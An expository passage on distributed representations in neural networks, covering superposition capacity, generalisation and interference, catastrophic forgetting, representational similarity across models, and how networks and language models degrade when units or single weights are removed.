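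The network has three layers. The bottom layer represents letters in particular positions, and the top layer represents elements of meaning, called sememes. Each middle unit responds to any of a set of *w* words, such as the four-letter words beginning with a certain letter, and each word turns on *u* middle units. A middle unit sends input to every sememe that belongs to any word in its set. A sememe turns on only if it receives input from all the active middle units.

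The correct sememes always come on, because the word itself is in every active set. The possible error is an extra sememe. Suppose each sememe belongs to a proportion *p* of all words, independently of the others. For a given wrong sememe and one active set:

- The chance that none of the other *w* − 1 words in the set has the sememe is (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1).
- The chance that at least one does, so that the middle unit supports the wrong sememe, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1).

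An error requires all *u* active units to support it, so its probability is

*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1))^*u*

With *p* = 0.01, *w* = 20 and *u* = 5, each unit supports a given wrong sememe with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.174, and all five units support it with probability 0.174⁵, or about 0.00016. For 1,000 words, the middle layer needs 1,000 × 5 / 20 = 250 units, a quarter as many as a local code. Errors are rare for any one sememe, but if there are 1,000 sememes, about one word in seven will have at least one extra sememe.

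Broader units can reduce the errors. Doubling both *w* and *u* leaves the number of middle units at 250 but cuts *f* to 0.000013. If the sets grow to 160 words and the active units to 40, *f* rises to 0.00012, because most sets now contain some word with the wrong sememe. The scheme also depends on each sememe being rare. In the original case, raising *p* to 0.1 increases *f* to 0.48 and makes the scheme useless.

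The example has four words for every weight into a sememe unit, which is more than Cover's two. This doesn't contradict Cover's result, because most of the sortings he counted divide the patterns roughly in half, whereas each sememe here picks out only 1% of the words, and the calculation tolerates some errors. Hinton and colleagues add that training could correct the most frequent mistakes, so the formula probably underestimates what such a network can do. They trained a small network that was right 99.9% of the time, which demonstrated that shared units can learn arbitrary pairings. But it had 20 middle units for 20 words, so it didn't show that a network can manage with fewer units than words.

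### Nearly perpendicular directions

When activations are graded, a concept can have its own direction even if it has no unit of its own. The overlap between two directions is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights, after each direction is scaled to length 1. Perpendicular directions have an overlap of zero, so reading one picks up nothing from the other. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) bases its account of superposition partly on this fact.

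Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove it by choosing directions at random. Let every weight in each of *m* directions be +1/√*n* or −1/√*n*, decided by a coin toss. The overlap between two directions is then the average of *n* random values of +1 and −1, which is usually close to zero when *n* is large. The chance that its size exceeds some limit μ is at most 2e^(−*n*μ²/2). There are fewer than *m*²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is less than *m*²e^(−*n*μ²/2). As long as

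*m* ≤ e^(*n*μ²/4)

this chance is below 1, and at least one set of coin tosses must give *m* directions that all satisfy the limit.

With 10,000 dimensions and a maximum overlap of 0.1, which puts every pair of directions within about six degrees of perpendicular, the formula guarantees room for e²⁵, or about 72 billion, directions. With 1,000 dimensions and the same overlap, it guarantees only 12, fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly perpendicular. The true maximum may be much higher, but the guaranteed number depends strongly on having many dimensions or accepting larger overlaps.

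When there are more directions than dimensions, some of them must overlap. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap among *m* directions in *n* dimensions. When *m* is much larger than *n*, this limit is about 1/√*n*, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

### What interference costs

Overlaps cause interference. Reading concept A along its own direction gives A's strength plus, for every other concept present, that concept's strength times its overlap with A. If *s* concepts are present with strengths of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds μ, the error is at most *s*μ. With ten concepts present, a μ of 0.05 keeps the error below 0.5. By the formula above, a million concepts would then need about 22,000 units. Keeping the same error bound with 20 concepts present means halving μ, which quadruples the number of units to about 88,000.

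Garg and colleagues prove that nearly this much growth is unavoidable if a fixed weighted sum has to read each concept accurately in every case. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of concepts consistent with the activations needs far fewer units, a number proportional to *s* log(*m*/*s*). But a unit in the next layer computes only one weighted sum, so it cannot run this search. Garg and colleagues also show that applying a function to the sum does not significantly raise the limit on the number of concepts.

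The worst case requires the errors to reinforce one another. Usually some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates what is enough for typical inputs. For random directions without other noise, the error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

*n* ≥ (2*s*/ε²) ln(2*m*/δ)

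For a million concepts, ten of them present, an error below 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, this comes to about 1,500 units instead of 22,000. Doubling the number of concepts present only doubles the number of units needed. The calculation assumes that the directions are unrelated to which concepts occur together. Vompa notes that a network may give "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, so that each helps in reading the other. This helps when the two occur together, but not when the text is about Christmas in July.

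Small overlaps between pairs of concept directions do not guarantee that the concepts can be read from a sum of those directions. Shi and colleagues describe three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, its reading is correct and the other two are negative. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three are exact. When all three concepts are equally strong, their directions add up to zero, so the activations are the same as when no concept is present and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

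A network also has to compute its concepts from its input, which takes more units than representing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of logical tasks, *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features. This limit is far larger than *n* but far smaller than the number of features *n* neurons can represent, which is exponential in *n*.

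### The counting argument against dedicated units

The argument that a network cannot give every concept its own unit is short:

1. There are more useful concepts than units.
2. The network represents all of them.
3. Therefore, some concepts have no unit of their own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, since *n* units can be dedicated to at most *n* concepts, but the premises are less certain. Nobody has counted the useful concepts, and the total depends on what counts as a concept. Hinton asks in his lecture whether there is a neuron for "big yellow Volkswagen". If every such combination is a concept, the first premise is trivially true, but the network could still have dedicated units for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen". To show that simple concepts must share units too, we would need to show that there are more of them than units. Garg and colleagues plausibly regard the number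 of concepts needed to produce text as vast, but they don't give a count.

The number of concepts the argument needs also depends on which units are included. In Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Nordfors examined, an argument about a single layer needs more concepts than that layer's 17,408 neurons. If a concept's unit may be anywhere in the model, the argument needs more than 1.1 million concepts.

The second premise can fail because a network may leave out rare or unimportant concepts, as some of the small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues do. Every concept the network does represent could then have its own unit.

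Even if we grant both premises, the argument rules out very little. Suppose a layer of 17,408 units represents 100,000 concepts. It could dedicate 17,000 units to one concept each and represent the other 83,000 concepts with the remaining 408 units. If those 83,000 concepts were assigned random directions over the 408 units, Vompa's formula implies that about three of them could be present at once with the same error and failure rate as before. About 98% of the layer's units would then be single-concept units. This arrangement would be poor for most purposes, but having more concepts than units doesn't rule it out.

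Shi and colleagues describe a measure of this trade-off. It assigns each concept a fraction of a dimension, according to how much its direction overlaps with the others, and the fractions add up to at most *n*. A concept whose direction is perpendicular to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each of the three concepts in the plane gets two thirds. Giving one concept its own dimension therefore leaves less room for the others, and training determines which concepts get their own.

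If each concept has its own unit, a new concept needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues also argue that such a unit can be hard to find even when many units are spare. In a collection of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that any unit is connected to a particular set of six is about one in a million. A distributed code avoids this problem because the network can form a new pattern by slightly adjusting many existing connections. The argument has some force for brains, where each cell connects to only a small fraction of the others, but little for the MLP neurons of a transformer, each of which can receive input from the whole residual stream.

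*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that having more features than neurons forces some neurons to serve several features, but that polysemantic neurons do not prove there are more features than neurons. If a layer has one unit per feature, as in the previous section, rotating its axes makes its units polysemantic, even though the feature directions are still perpendicular and the layer has enough dimensions for all of them.

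## Similar patterns for similar things, and the generalisation that follows

The chimpanzee and the gorilla have similar patterns in the six-unit code, so a later unit that learns to respond to one will respond partly to the other. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations generalises in this way automatically.

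### Learning that chimpanzees like onions

Suppose the six units feed an output unit for "likes onions", which adds up its weighted inputs. All the weights start at zero, and the output should be 1 for things that like onions and 0 for everything else. The chimpanzee's pattern, 111000, has three active units, so adding 1/3 to each of their weights gives the chimpanzee an output of 1. The gorilla's pattern, 110100, uses two of those weights, so its output rises to 2/3. The hammer's pattern, 000011, uses none of them, so its output stays at 0.

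In general, if training adds *c* times pattern *a* to the weights, the output for another pattern *b* changes by

*c* × (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ)

The sum in brackets is the overlap between the two patterns, calculated as before but without scaling each pattern to length 1. For on/off units, it is the number of units active in both patterns. In a local code, the patterns for different things don't overlap, so the network would have to learn about the gorilla separately.

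Now suppose that gorillas turn out to dislike onions. A standard way to correct the network is the delta rule, which changes each weight by

learning rate × (target − output) × activation

With a learning rate of 1/3, one step removes the whole error for a pattern with three active units. The gorilla's output is 2/3 too high, so the weights from units 1, 2 and 4 each fall by 2/9. This brings the gorilla's output to 0, but it also lowers the chimpanzee's from 1 to 5/9. The table shows the weights and outputs as the two lessons alternate, and includes the rope (001010), which the network is never trained on.

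| After | Units 1 and 2, each | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chimpanzee lesson | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| First gorilla lesson | 1/9 | 1/3 | −2/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second chimpanzee lesson | 7/27 | 13/27 | −2/9 | 1 | 8/27 | 13/27 |
| Many more of each | 1/5 | 3/5 | −2/5 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 |

Each round cuts the remaining error to 4/9 of its previous size. In the end, most of the chimpanzee's output comes from unit 3, which distinguishes the two apes. Adding gibbons and orangutans that also dislike onions, each with units 1 and 2 and a unit of its own, strengthens the effect. The weight from unit 3 settles at 7/9 and the shared weights at 1/9 each. An unfamiliar ape with units 1 and 2 would get an output of 2/9, compared with 2/3 after the first chimpanzee lesson. The network now associates liking onions mainly with chimpanzees,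 not with apes in general. Hinton and colleagues point out that this requires patterns with one part that all apes share and another that distinguishes them.

Generalisation and interference are the same effect, and whether it helps depends on whether things with overlapping patterns need similar outputs. If gorillas did like onions, the 2/3 they gained from the first lesson would be a good guess. Because they don't, it is an error, and correcting it damages what the network learned about chimpanzees.

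This can go wrong, as it does for the rope. Unit 3 is active for ropes as well as chimpanzees, so moving the fact to unit 3 raises the rope's output to 3/5 and brings the network closer to treating a rope as something that likes onions.

### Overlap in a language model

Training a deep network changes the patterns in its middle layers as well as the weights that read them, so counting shared active units is no longer enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, uses a more general formula for how a small training step on example *x* changes the prediction for example *x*′:

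change in log-probabilities for *x*′ ≈ −*η* × *A*(*x*′) × *K*(*x*′, *x*) × *G*(*x*, *y*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *G* is the error signal for the trained example with its answer *y*, and *A* converts changes in the network's raw outputs into changes in log-probability. *K* replaces the overlap and compares how the outputs for the two examples would respond to a small change in each weight. For the onion unit, whose output is a plain weighted sum, *K* equals the overlap between the two input patterns. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that *K* stays fairly stable during training in an example with handwritten digits.

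Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, observed such spreading in language models. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model became more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker for questions about other themes, such as countries or jobs.

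The lower the probability a model assigned to the key word in the text before training, the more the word spread afterwards. Words with an initial probability above about one in a thousand spread little. Sun and colleagues cut the unwanted spread by 50–95% with two methods. One rewrote the text to introduce the surprising word more gradually, and the other discarded the largest weight updates. They did not measure the overlap between the models' internal patterns, but the effect was weaker on other themes, as one would expect if overlap were the cause.

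### Catastrophic interference

In the onion example, the network eventually learns both lessons if they alternate. If the chimpanzee lessons stop before the gorilla lessons begin, nothing repairs the damage the gorilla lessons do to the earlier learning. When a network learns one whole task after another, this kind of damage can erase most of what it learned from the first task. Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

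Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested how this depends on the similarity of the tasks. People and small networks learned where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120° clockwise. The learners then studied six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30° or 180°, before returning to the first six. The networks had a separate input unit for each plant, so any overlap between the tasks had to arise in the hidden layer.

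When the two tasks' angles differed by 30°, the networks learned the second task quickly but then applied its angle to the first plants too. When the angles differed by 180°, they learned the second task more slowly and kept using the first angle for the first plants. Holton and colleagues measured the angle between the sets of directions that the hidden layer used for the two tasks. It was 0° when the tasks differed by 30°, and 90° when they differed by 180°. The networks had reused their existing directions for the similar task and built new, perpendicular ones for the dissimilar task.

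The roughly 300 people showed a milder version of the same trade-off. Among those who learned a second angle 30° from the first, 47.5% mostly applied the new angle when they returned to the old plants. These people were better than the rest at working out a plant's winter position when they had never received winter feedback on it, but worse at remembering each plant's summer position. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found that similar but not identical tasks cause interference in a network, while identical ones speed up learning.

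Common remedies either protect old weights, repeat old lessons or reduce overlap:

- **Replay** mixes old examples with new ones, as the alternating onion lessons do. It keeps the benefits of shared units, but the network needs access to the old examples or a substitute for them.
- **Elastic weight consolidation** makes it harder to change weights that were important for earlier tasks. As an extreme version, freezing the weights from units 1 to 3 after the first chimpanzee lesson would force the whole gorilla correction onto unit 4. That weight would fall to −2/3, and the network would get both apes right.
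- **Modular architectures** use different parts of the network for different tasks. Context gating, the approach in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, similarly uses a signal about the current task to control which units take part.

Hinton and colleagues note that patterns with no overlap would eliminate interference but would also leave the network unable to generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas.

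### A network that learned which people are alike

In the onion example, someone chose similar patterns for the apes. In Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, a network had to find suitable patterns by itself. It was trained on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people in the same arrangement. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and had to output the names of everyone who fitted.

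Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about which people were alike. These units fed a group of only six units, which had to represent each person as a pattern. Twelve input units for the relationships fed another group of six. Both groups fed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and finally 24 output units, one for each person. The trees contained 104 facts of this kind. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 passes and kept four for testing.

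Hinton examined the incoming weights of the six person units to see what they had learned. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italian people. Another represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third represented the branch of the family. Hinton had not given the network any of these features. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the same position in the other family tree. What the network learned about one family therefore helped it with the other.

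None of the six person units represented a person's sex, although the network had to distinguish an aunt from an uncle. The sex of the person in the question was redundant because the relationship determines the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units was devoted to the sex of the answer. Someone who searched only the person units for "male" or "female" would have found neither, even though the network used the distinction correctly.

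Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting weights. It got all four held-out facts right the first time and three the second. The test was very small, but simple associations between inputs and answers could not have produced this result. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so direct association would have favoured the wrong people. The network did show slight interference between the families, because in every test case that Hinton displays it slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family.

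### Comparing networks by their distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two networks using the distances between their activity patterns. A researcher gives both networks the same inputs, measures the distance between every pair of patterns within each network, and correlates the two lists of distances. Researchers can therefore use RSA when they can't compare networks unit by unit because the networks have different numbers of units or use them differently.

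Suppose a second network represents the four things from the onion example with only two units. Their activations are (2, 5) for the chimpanzee, (0, 7) for the gorilla, (7, 0) for the hammer and (5, 2) for the rope. Adding up the differences between activations, unit by unit, gives these distances:

| Pair | Six-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee and gorilla | 2 | 4 |
| Hammer and rope | 2 | 4 |
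| Chimpanzee and rope | 3 | 6 |
| Chimpanzee and hammer | 5 | 10 |
| Gorilla and rope | 5 | 10 |
| Gorilla and hammer | 5 | 14 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.95, so the networks have nearly the same similarity structure even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other. Researchers often use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two activation vectors, so rotating the axes does not change it.

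Two other common measures are mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment (CKA). Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of each input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. In the example, with *k* = 1, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 1. CKA compares the networks' complete tables of pairwise overlaps, after adjusting for their averages and overall scale. CKA depends mostly on the broadest differences among the inputs.

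### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge towards a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They compared each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model with the matching picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model, and found more overlap for more capable language models.

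In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that the scores in such comparisons can rise with network size even if the networks' representations are unrelated. For two unrelated networks, the expected CKA score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Since researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, these models have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

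To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. This reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that the overall structure of their representations converges.

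The correction may distort the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the chance level for the best layer pair depends on how many dimensions the representations effectively use, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall structure converges.

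Nearest-neighbour overlap has a different weakness, because it depends on the size of the collection. If there are only 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a picture of a car may have little in common with it beyond showing vehicles. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car.

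A larger collection makes the test stricter because the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the original item. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this. But pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so models can still agree under the stricter test. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. These models seem to agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within each category. Longer captions helped only up to about 100–250 words.

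*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It connects all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and finds that more capable models share more of these links, though they agree much less on the links' lengths. But Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the shared links are weak evidence for agreement at a larger scale.

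Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision models levelled off in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were shortened to a tenth of their length. But the best overlap between separately trained vision and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

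Some similarity between networks may come from their design rather than what they learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. A high score is therefore poor evidence of shared knowledge unless it exceeds the score for comparable untrained networks.

### What distances reveal without readable units

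Someone who knows only the overlaps in the six-unit code, and not what any unit represents, can predict that teaching the network about chimpanzees will change its responses to gorillas twice as much as its responses to ropes, and leave its responses to hammers unchanged. Similarly, Holton and colleagues could explain why their networks forgot the first task by comparing the directions the networks used for the two tasks, without interpreting any hidden unit.

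Plaut and McClelland argue that a model of the brain should above all reproduce the similarity structure of the brain's representations, and that the interpretability of individual units matters less. They cite recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. Pictures of natural and artificial objects produced patterns of activity there that formed clusters much like those in trained networks.

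Distances between patterns show which items the network represents similarly, but not why. Chimpanzees and gorillas might be close together because they are apes, because they are hairy or because they often appear in the same photographs. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to add inputs that differ in only one of these respects, such as hairy animals that are not apes.

The distances between patterns cannot show whether a concept has its own unit. In a local code, where each concept has its own unit, every concept is equally far from every other. Rotating the axes leaves those distances unchanged, but the concepts then no longer have their own units.

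## Graceful degradation when units are damaged

Removing a unit can show what that unit contributes, which distances cannot. If each concept has its own unit, the network loses one concept and keeps the others. Removing a unit that many concepts share usually makes the network slightly worse at each of them. Researchers call this gradual loss graceful degradation.

### The size and the spread of the loss

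Some definitions consider only the size of the loss. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) calls degradation graceful if performance falls gradually as failures accumulate, without an abrupt collapse. A local code can meet this condition. In a network with one unit for each of 20 words, tested equally on all of them, accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points with each failed unit, even though each failure wipes out one word and leaves the rest untouched. To distinguish local from distributed codes, a definition must also specify how the loss spreads over the items.

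When a unit in a distributed code fails, the loss is spread over many items, but it isn't necessarily small. ASCII gives each of 128 characters a different pattern of seven binary digits. If the last digit is lost, every character becomes indistinguishable from one other, as B (1000010) does from C (1000011), and a reader who guessed between the two would be right only half the time. A local code with one unit for each character would lose only a single character if a unit failed. ASCII is fragile because it uses every available pattern. A distributed code can tolerate damage if it leaves enough patterns unused that a damaged pattern is still closer to the right item's pattern than to any other item's.

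Damage tolerance also depends on how later units use the code. In the simplified word network that Hinton and colleagues used for their error formula, a sememe (an element of meaning) came on only if every active middle unit supported it, so one missing connection could keep a correct sememe off. Hinton and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold and adding middle units to offset the extra wrong sememes this would activate. Alternatively, each middle unit could block the sememes that none of its words has. If one blocking connection is missing, other units can still block the wrong sememe.

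### Removing a unit from the word network

Hinton and colleagues also damaged the small network they had trained on arbitrary pairings of words and meanings. Its 20 words had three letters each. It had 30 letter units, ten for each position in the word, and 30 sememe units. Each sememe had a 20% chance of belonging to any given word, so a typical meaning contained about six sememes. The 20 middle units between these layers were each connected to every letter unit and every sememe unit. Many middle units helped represent each word.

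The intact network was 99.9% accurate, which implies about ten errors in 10,000 tests. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors. If a separate middle unit had represented each word, removing one would have caused about 500 errors, all on the same word. Instead, removing a unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words.

In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. This happened because connections among the sememe units make each familiar meaning a stable pattern, or attractor, towards which similar patterns move. In an intact network, these connections correct small mistakes, but if a missing unit leaves the input ambiguous, they may complete the wrong meaning. Average performance can therefore degrade gracefully even though individual answers are completely wrong.

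### Why words recover without practice

In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to every connection of the middle units. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. The starting accuracy was below 99.9% because they had given the network less time to settle on an answer. When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had at the same accuracy during its original training. They had predicted this by arguing geometrically that adding noise to nearly perfect weights produces weights very different from others with the same accuracy.

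The network's error rate also fell substantially on a few words left out of the retraining. Spellings were paired with meanings at random, so the practised words held no clues to the omitted ones.

Retraining a damaged network on some items can also reduce its errors on others. Suppose an output unit adds up its weighted inputs from three units, and its weights are correct for items with the patterns 110, 011 and 101. Noise then adds 0.3 to each weight, making the output 0.6 too high for every item. Retraining on the first two items with the delta rule brings their errors to zero. The weights are now off by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, so the output for the third item is only 0.2 too high, even though the network was not retrained on it.

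With different noise, retraining on the first two items could make the third worse. But if the noise in the three weights is independent and equally large on average, retraining reduces the third item's average squared error by a third. In a local code, the third item would have its own weight, which retraining on the other two would not change.

Shared weights caused interference when the network learned that gorillas dislike onions, but they help it recover from damage. The weights were right for every item before the damage, so relearning some items tends to remove noise from weights that the others also use. Hinton and colleagues call this spontaneous recovery of the other items a "qualitative signature" of distributed representations.

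### Reading errors after brain damage

The word network's mistakes resemble those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that some adults acquire after brain damage. They may read RIVER as "ocean" (Plaut and Shallice, 1993, *Deep Dyslexia*). They also confuse words that look alike, and they read concrete words better than abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice write that there was little understanding of why virtually all known patients had this combination of symptoms.

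It is puzzling that someone would read PEACH as "apricot" if each word has its own entry in memory. Hinton and colleagues point out that the reader seems to have found the entry for PEACH, since the answer is so close in meaning, yet cannot say the word. A network with shared units has no separate entry for each word. The letters of PEACH give the sememe units approximately the right input, and those units may then settle on the meaning of "apricot".

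In 1991 Hinton and Tim Shallice tested this kind of explanation by damaging a network they had trained to produce meanings from spellings. Plaut and Shallice report that the damaged network made both semantic and visual errors, as patients do. Attractors can explain both kinds of error. Words with similar meanings have neighbouring attractors, so damage can make the network settle into the wrong one. Damage can also send a word to the meaning of a similarly spelled word, because the two start the settling process from similar patterns.

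*Attractor dynamics in word recognition* found that healthy people also make both visual and semantic errors when the words they see are degraded. The network did the same when it received degraded input without any lesion, so these errors do not prove that units are missing. They are evidence that a reader settles into stable patterns of meaning, but they don't show how many units represent each word.

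### Spare copies

A local code can degrade gracefully if it has several units per item, as most localist theories assume. Rolls's *Cortical coding* lists graceful degradation as an advantage of distributed codes over local ones, because losing one neuron in a local code may mean losing a whole representation. This is true when each item has only one unit. Suppose instead that each word has three identical units, any one of which is enough, and that damage destroys each unit independently with a probability of 0.1. The probability of losing all three, and so the word, is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. With 20 words, the chance of losing at least one is about 2%.

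Survival after random damage is therefore not enough to establish that a code is distributed. The copies do require 60 units, three times as many as the middle layer of the 1986 network. But someone studying a brain or a large model rarely knows how many units the task requires, so the total is of little help. Other tests separate the two schemes better:

| Test | Three copies per word | Shared units |
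|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit | No word is lost | Several words become slightly less reliable |
| Keep removing units at random | Words disappear one by one | Many words become less reliable together |
| Remove the units for one word | Three units erase that word and no other | Other words suffer too |
| Add noise, then retrain on some words | Omitted words do not recover | Omitted words partly recover |

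The second test requires recording accuracy for each word, because average accuracy can fall smoothly in both schemes. In the retraining test, if noise disturbs connections that all words use, such as those among the sememe units, retraining may repair those connections and improve accuracy on the omitted words even when the middle layer is local. Hinton and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise only to the connections of the middle units.

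Dropout can make a network robust by switching off random units during training, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* states a theorem that networks trained this way degrade gracefully, and attributes this to their distributed representation. But dropout could also encourage a network to form spare copies of units.

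Many language models, including the LLaMA family, have no dropout layers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that randomly dropping 1% of the outputs of higher MLP layers in one model reduced accuracy on a question-answering test from 70.1% to 67.5%, whereas adding a little noise to the activations did not reduce it.

A network may also compensate after the damage. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) describes research on "self-repair", in which later components of a language model make up for the removal of earlier ones. The model can therefore keep working even if the lost component had no copy and its information was not spread over many units.

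### Random damage to language models

Large language models tolerate a good deal of random damage. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) switched off up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models with 70 billion weights or more. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only gradually. However, these models have about 1.1 billion neurons by the paper's broad definition. A random set of 1,000 has only about a one-in-a-million chance of including any particular neuron, so the experiment was very unlikely to find a few indispensable ones.

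Pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller, supports a similar conclusion about typical weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work showing that pruning can remove 30–50% of a model's weights without retraining. Performance collapses quickly beyond a certain threshold. But this method removes the smallest weights first, so its success mainly shows that those weights contribute little.

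### One weight among billions

Damage to a few carefully chosen places has a very different effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish. They call such a weight a super weight. For comparison, they kept it and removed 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model:

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
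|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in *W*₂, the second matrix of an early MLP block, and connects one MLP neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. It amplifies the neuron's large activation into a very large value. Later layers add to the stream without replacing it, so this value persists through most of the model. Removing the super weight reduced the value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the value but left the weight at zero, accuracy recovered only to 50.1%, so the weight must also act in other ways.

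Enormous values of this kind were already known as massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, use the term for activations that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations in a layer's output for a short passage. These occurred in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting them to zero reduced the model's mean accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, while zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

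### Essential units without concepts

A unit whose loss ruins a model isn't necessarily a grandmother cell. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its average over many texts, and accuracy was 68.94%, practically the same as in the intact model. A unit for bridges would be useless if its activation were the same whether or not the text mentioned a bridge. The massive activations are useful despite being nearly constant, so they act like the bias *b* in the formula for a unit.

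This bias affects the attention blocks. After massive activations appear, later tokens give much of their attention to the tokens that carry them, even if those tokens have little meaning. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias terms in their attention blocks did not develop massive activations.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, triggered massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B with strings of five random tokens. They found that one coordinate of the first token's vector had an unusually high value as it entered an early MLP block. They then replaced the vector with random numbers. The block produced massive activations when the largest number was in that coordinate, but not when it was in either of two others they tried. When this coordinate is large, nearly all of the block's output comes through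 a single MLP neuron. That neuron has a specialised role that does not depend on the text containing a meaningful concept.

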